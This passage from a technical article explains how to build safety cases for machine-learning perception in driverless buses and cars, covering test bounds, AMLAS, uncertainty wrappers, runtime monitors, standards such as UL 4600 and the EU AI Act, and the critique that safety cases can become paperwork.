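Here $t$ is the upper confidence limit from the test and $\ell$ is the share of labels that are wrong. A monitor catches a share $d$ of the component's failures during operation. A share $o$ of the component's use falls outside the stated conditions, and a scope check catches a share $c$ of that use. The inequality makes worst-case assumptions about what can't be tested, namely that every wrong label hides a failure and that the component always fails outside its stated conditions.

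Their example is a stop-sign detector that is allowed to miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of images. Each row of the table adds one consideration.

| Consideration | Highest acceptable test limit $t$ |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| Up to 0.05% of use is outside the stated conditions | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of failures | 0.21% |
| A GPS check catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.25% |
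| Up to 0.1% of labels are wrong | 0.15% |

In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but with so small a sample the researchers can claim only 30% at their chosen confidence level of 99.99%. Possible label errors also lower the number of signs the detector is allowed to miss. Leaving aside the other considerations, that limit is 148 signs in 100,000 images if all the labels are right, but 63 if 0.1% of them might be wrong.

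The operator needs more confidence in each limit than in the total, as with the limits for many candidate models. If each of four limits has 98.75% confidence, all four hold together with at least 95% confidence.

### The repaired argument

Each step below contains a claim, some invented evidence for it, and an observation that would count against it.

1. The score counts the misses that matter. A miss means that the detector reports a person too late for the bus to stop, and engineers worked out the deadline from the brakes and the speed limit. A near-collision with somebody whom the detector had found "in time" would show that the deadline is wrong.
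2. There are enough tests. The detector missed 20 of 20,000 people on 2,000 drives. With a correlation of 0.2 within each drive, this is equivalent to about seven misses in 7,100 independent encounters, and the limit is 0.22%. If later drives showed a higher correlation, this limit would be too low.
3. The tests represent the conditions of use. While people still drove the buses, a test team picked encounters at random from continuous recordings on the 12 routes, without using the detector to find them. Service records with a much larger share of night encounters would undermine the claim.
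4. The tests cover rare dangerous cases. A random sample contains too few of these, so the operator makes a separate claim that the detector finds at least 99% of child-sized dummies that run out from behind a parked van. It has found all of them in 300 staged runs. A cluster of misses in some other situation would reveal a gap in the list of staged cases.
5. Conditions stay within the stated limits. Snow and diversions affect at most 0.1% of encounters, and a thermometer and GPS check takes the bus out of service in at least 90% of those cases, which leaves 0.01%. The operator would have to withdraw the claim if its logs showed more snow or diversions, or a change of camera.
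6. The test data are independent of training and selection. The team filmed the drives after the developer had finished version 4.2, kept the recordings from the developer, and ran the detector on them once. An earlier run in the access log would refute this.
7. The labels are right. Two teams labelled every encounter separately and then resolved their disagreements. If each overlooks at most 1% of pedestrians, independently of the other, both overlook at most 0.01%. A third team could test this by looking for people whom both had overlooked.

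The operator has no monitor for misses yet, so $d$ is zero. The total is 0.22% + 0.01% + 0.01% = 0.24%, just within the claimed 0.25%.

A miss rate of 0.25% would still mean 2,500 misses a year, 25,000 times as many as the operator tolerates. Further testing cannot show that this detector meets the target, because even its measured miss rate is far too high. The evidence might justify using the detector to warn a human driver, but not operating without a driver.

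To run the buses without a driver, the operator would have to show that when the detector misses somebody, the rest of the bus fails to prevent harm at most once in 25,000 encounters. By the failure-free bound, that takes about 75,000 such encounters without a failure of the backup, which would take the fleet about 75 years at its expected rate of misses. A simulator could produce these encounters sooner, but its results would be valid evidence only if they match reality.

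Label errors could still undermine the safety argument for a far better detector. If one label in a million might be wrong, even 30 million encounters without a miss could not support the target, because $\ell$ alone would be ten times the permitted rate.

### AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building such an argument alongside the component itself. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through its six stages with a stop-sign detector:

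1. Scope. Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle. For instance, the detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
2. Requirements. They translate these into measurable targets for the model. Here the target is a mean average precision, a combined score for finding, classifying and locating objects, of at least 0.90 across listed levels of rain, fog, glare and other conditions.
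3. Data. They specify, collect and check the data.
4. Learning. Developers train candidate models, choose one, and record the reasons for their decisions.
5. Verification. Testers try the chosen model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the vehicle, test it again, and monitor the assumptions behind the earlier stages.

A safety requirement can easily get lost in the second stage of the example. Mean average precision combines misses, false alarms and position errors, so it could stay at 0.90 while misses increased. Paterson and colleagues accept that one number is rarely enough and require evidence that a component meeting the 0.90 target also meets the original safety requirements.

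AMLAS has four criteria for data. Relevance means the data match the intended setting, and completeness means they cover the listed conditions. Accuracy includes correct labels, and balance concerns the number of examples of each kind. In the stop-sign example, the listed conditions make 1,728 combinations, and the developers need examples of every combination that can occur. They have images from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so they must remove images of signs that do not exist on British roads.

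The original AMLAS handbook, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), is stricter than ordinary machine-learning practice about who holds the test data. It requires three separate data sets. Developers use one for training and tuning and another for internal tests. They must not see the third, the verification data, because they could otherwise fix the model's failures on those particular cases without fixing the general weakness. The more critical the component, the more independent the testers should be, up to a separate team or organisation. The testers also keep a log of how they kept the verification data from the developers.

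People who collect verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect these data to contain a larger share of difficult cases than the model would meet in use. Such data help to find faults but cannot be used directly to estimate the failure rate in use, so the repaired argument keeps the staged runs separate from the random encounters.

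The model in the vehicle may differ from the one in the laboratory. In the example, the car's computer needs a compressed version with less precise parameters, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer. Automotive SPICE, the car industry's process model, also calls for testing both the trained and the deployed model, according to Eclipse S-CORE's *MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing*.

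### Uncertainty wrappers

A miss rate of 0.1% is an average over easy and difficult encounters, whereas an uncertainty wrapper, a separate program around the model, estimates the chance of error for each output. The wrapper's quality part uses a decision tree to sort inputs into groups with similar error rates, based on factors such as rain or a dirty lens. The tree is a series of simple questions that a human expert can read and check. Engineers then run the model on fresh calibration data and calculate an upper confidence limit on each group's error rate. The wrapper's scope part estimates the chance that the model is outside its intended conditions, for example from the vehicle's GPS position.

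*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) tested an uncertainty wrapper on a model that recognises German traffic signs. The test used series of ten images from a car approaching a sign, with simulated rain, darkness, blur and other defects. The model misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

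The wrapper also factored in how much the answers in a series agreed. For 65.9% of cases, it could put the chance of error at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. A vehicle could rely on the model in those cases and slow down in the others. When the researchers instead multiplied the error estimates for successive images, as if the errors were independent, the combined estimates were highly overconfident.

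The 99.9% needs some caution because the calibration images came from only 392 filmed approaches, each altered in 28 ways, and so contain much less information than the same number of independent images. Groß and colleagues also left out the scope part and used only data from within the intended conditions. For the bus, even 0.72% would be too high, since it is seven times the detector's average miss rate.

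Conformal prediction is another method that works with any model. Instead of a single answer, it gives a set large enough to include the right answer in, say, 99% of cases. This guarantee holds on average, not for each kind of case, and it may fail when the data shift, though some extensions address this (*Epistemic Deep Learning*, 2025).

### Runtime measures and their own error rates

The number of known failures limits what a test of a monitor can show. Even if a wrapper had flagged all 20 of the detector's misses, the operator could claim with 95% confidence only that the wrapper catches at least 86% of misses. To meet the target by itself, the wrapper would have to catch all but one in 25,000.

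Out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, are even harder to assess. Testers can measure how often they raise false alarms on familiar inputs. But Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to establish how many unfamiliar inputs they catch, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. They recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence and leaving them out of the safety calculation. The calculation can include a GPS check, because engineers can estimate how often vehicles cross a border and how often GPS detects the crossing.

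Such a detector raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar conditions are rare, as the disease alarm does at low prevalence. Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm on 5% of familiar stretches. Fewer than one alarm in 50 would then be real.

Drift monitors compare recent data with older data to find gradual changes. If a monitor checks 20 measurements a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get about 73 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the monitor would take longer to detect a real change.

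After an alarm, the system needs a fallback. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) describes a design that pairs the learned component with a simpler, verified safety path that performs less well. On the bus, the safety path might be a rule to brake for any radar echo ahead. The operator has to add the fallback's own risks, such as injuries from sudden stops, to the total.

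The operator can also release the detector in stages. If the first stage covers 1% of the service for three months, the detector will encounter about 2,500 pedestrians. A fault that affects one encounter in 100 would appear about 25 times, provided staff check the recordings rather than wait for collisions. A fault that affects one in 100,000 would have only a 2.5% chance of appearing. A clean first stage is therefore a good reason to move to a somewhat larger one, but it is weak evidence that the detector has no rare faults.

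### What standards require of test evidence

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case. The third edition dates from March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023) and was still the latest in June 2026. Its scope covers the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, explicitly including test data (UL, 2023).

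The standard also requires developers to address conditions they exclude from the operational design domain. If they exclude snow, they still have to argue that unexpected snow will be rare enough and that the vehicle can stop safely when it falls. The fifth step of the repaired argument would need to include claims like these.

UL 4600 defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk, according to UL Standards & Engagement. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that, for perception, the draft that went to a vote required at least the rates of misses and false alarms as evidence but let the manufacturer choose the tests. After release, manufacturers must track safety performance indicators, which are measurements from the fleet that show whether the safety case still holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use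 of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) examines how to tell whether a set of indicators covers the whole case. One way is to derive them from the argument itself, with at least one observation that would refute each step.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full international standard. Its topics include safety requirements, data, verification, assurance arguments and measures after deployment, according to *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* by UL Solutions, a company that sells help with compliance.

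The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of the premises into legal requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but lets them choose the values. These articles do not apply directly to the bus, because separate EU rules govern vehicle approval, but the European Commission must take them into account when it adds AI rules to the vehicle legislation.

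### The paperwork objection

Critics object that people can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the main dangers because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

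If a standard leaves the safety target open, a developer could write a complete argument for a target that is far too lenient. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 makes the creator of the safety case responsible for defining what "safe" means.

There is little evidence on how often safety cases for learned components change a decision. Paterson and colleagues describe one relevant case, in which assessors had applied AMLAS to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. In use, the tool could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had foreseen this hazard, and its discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis. Experience with the tool prompted the review, not the written safety argument. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating how effective AMLAS is.

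Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod inquiry could identify the bad assumptions partly because somebody had written a safety case, and that a bare test score would have given it less to examine. This is a fair reason to write the argument down, though doing so did not help the crew. A safety case is more likely to affect the decision if the operator settles beforehand which results would stop the release, and gives somebody outside the development team the authority to stop it. For the bus, the operator could agree to stop the release if there were more than 21 misses in the 20,000 encounters, because it could then no longer claim a limit of 0.25%.
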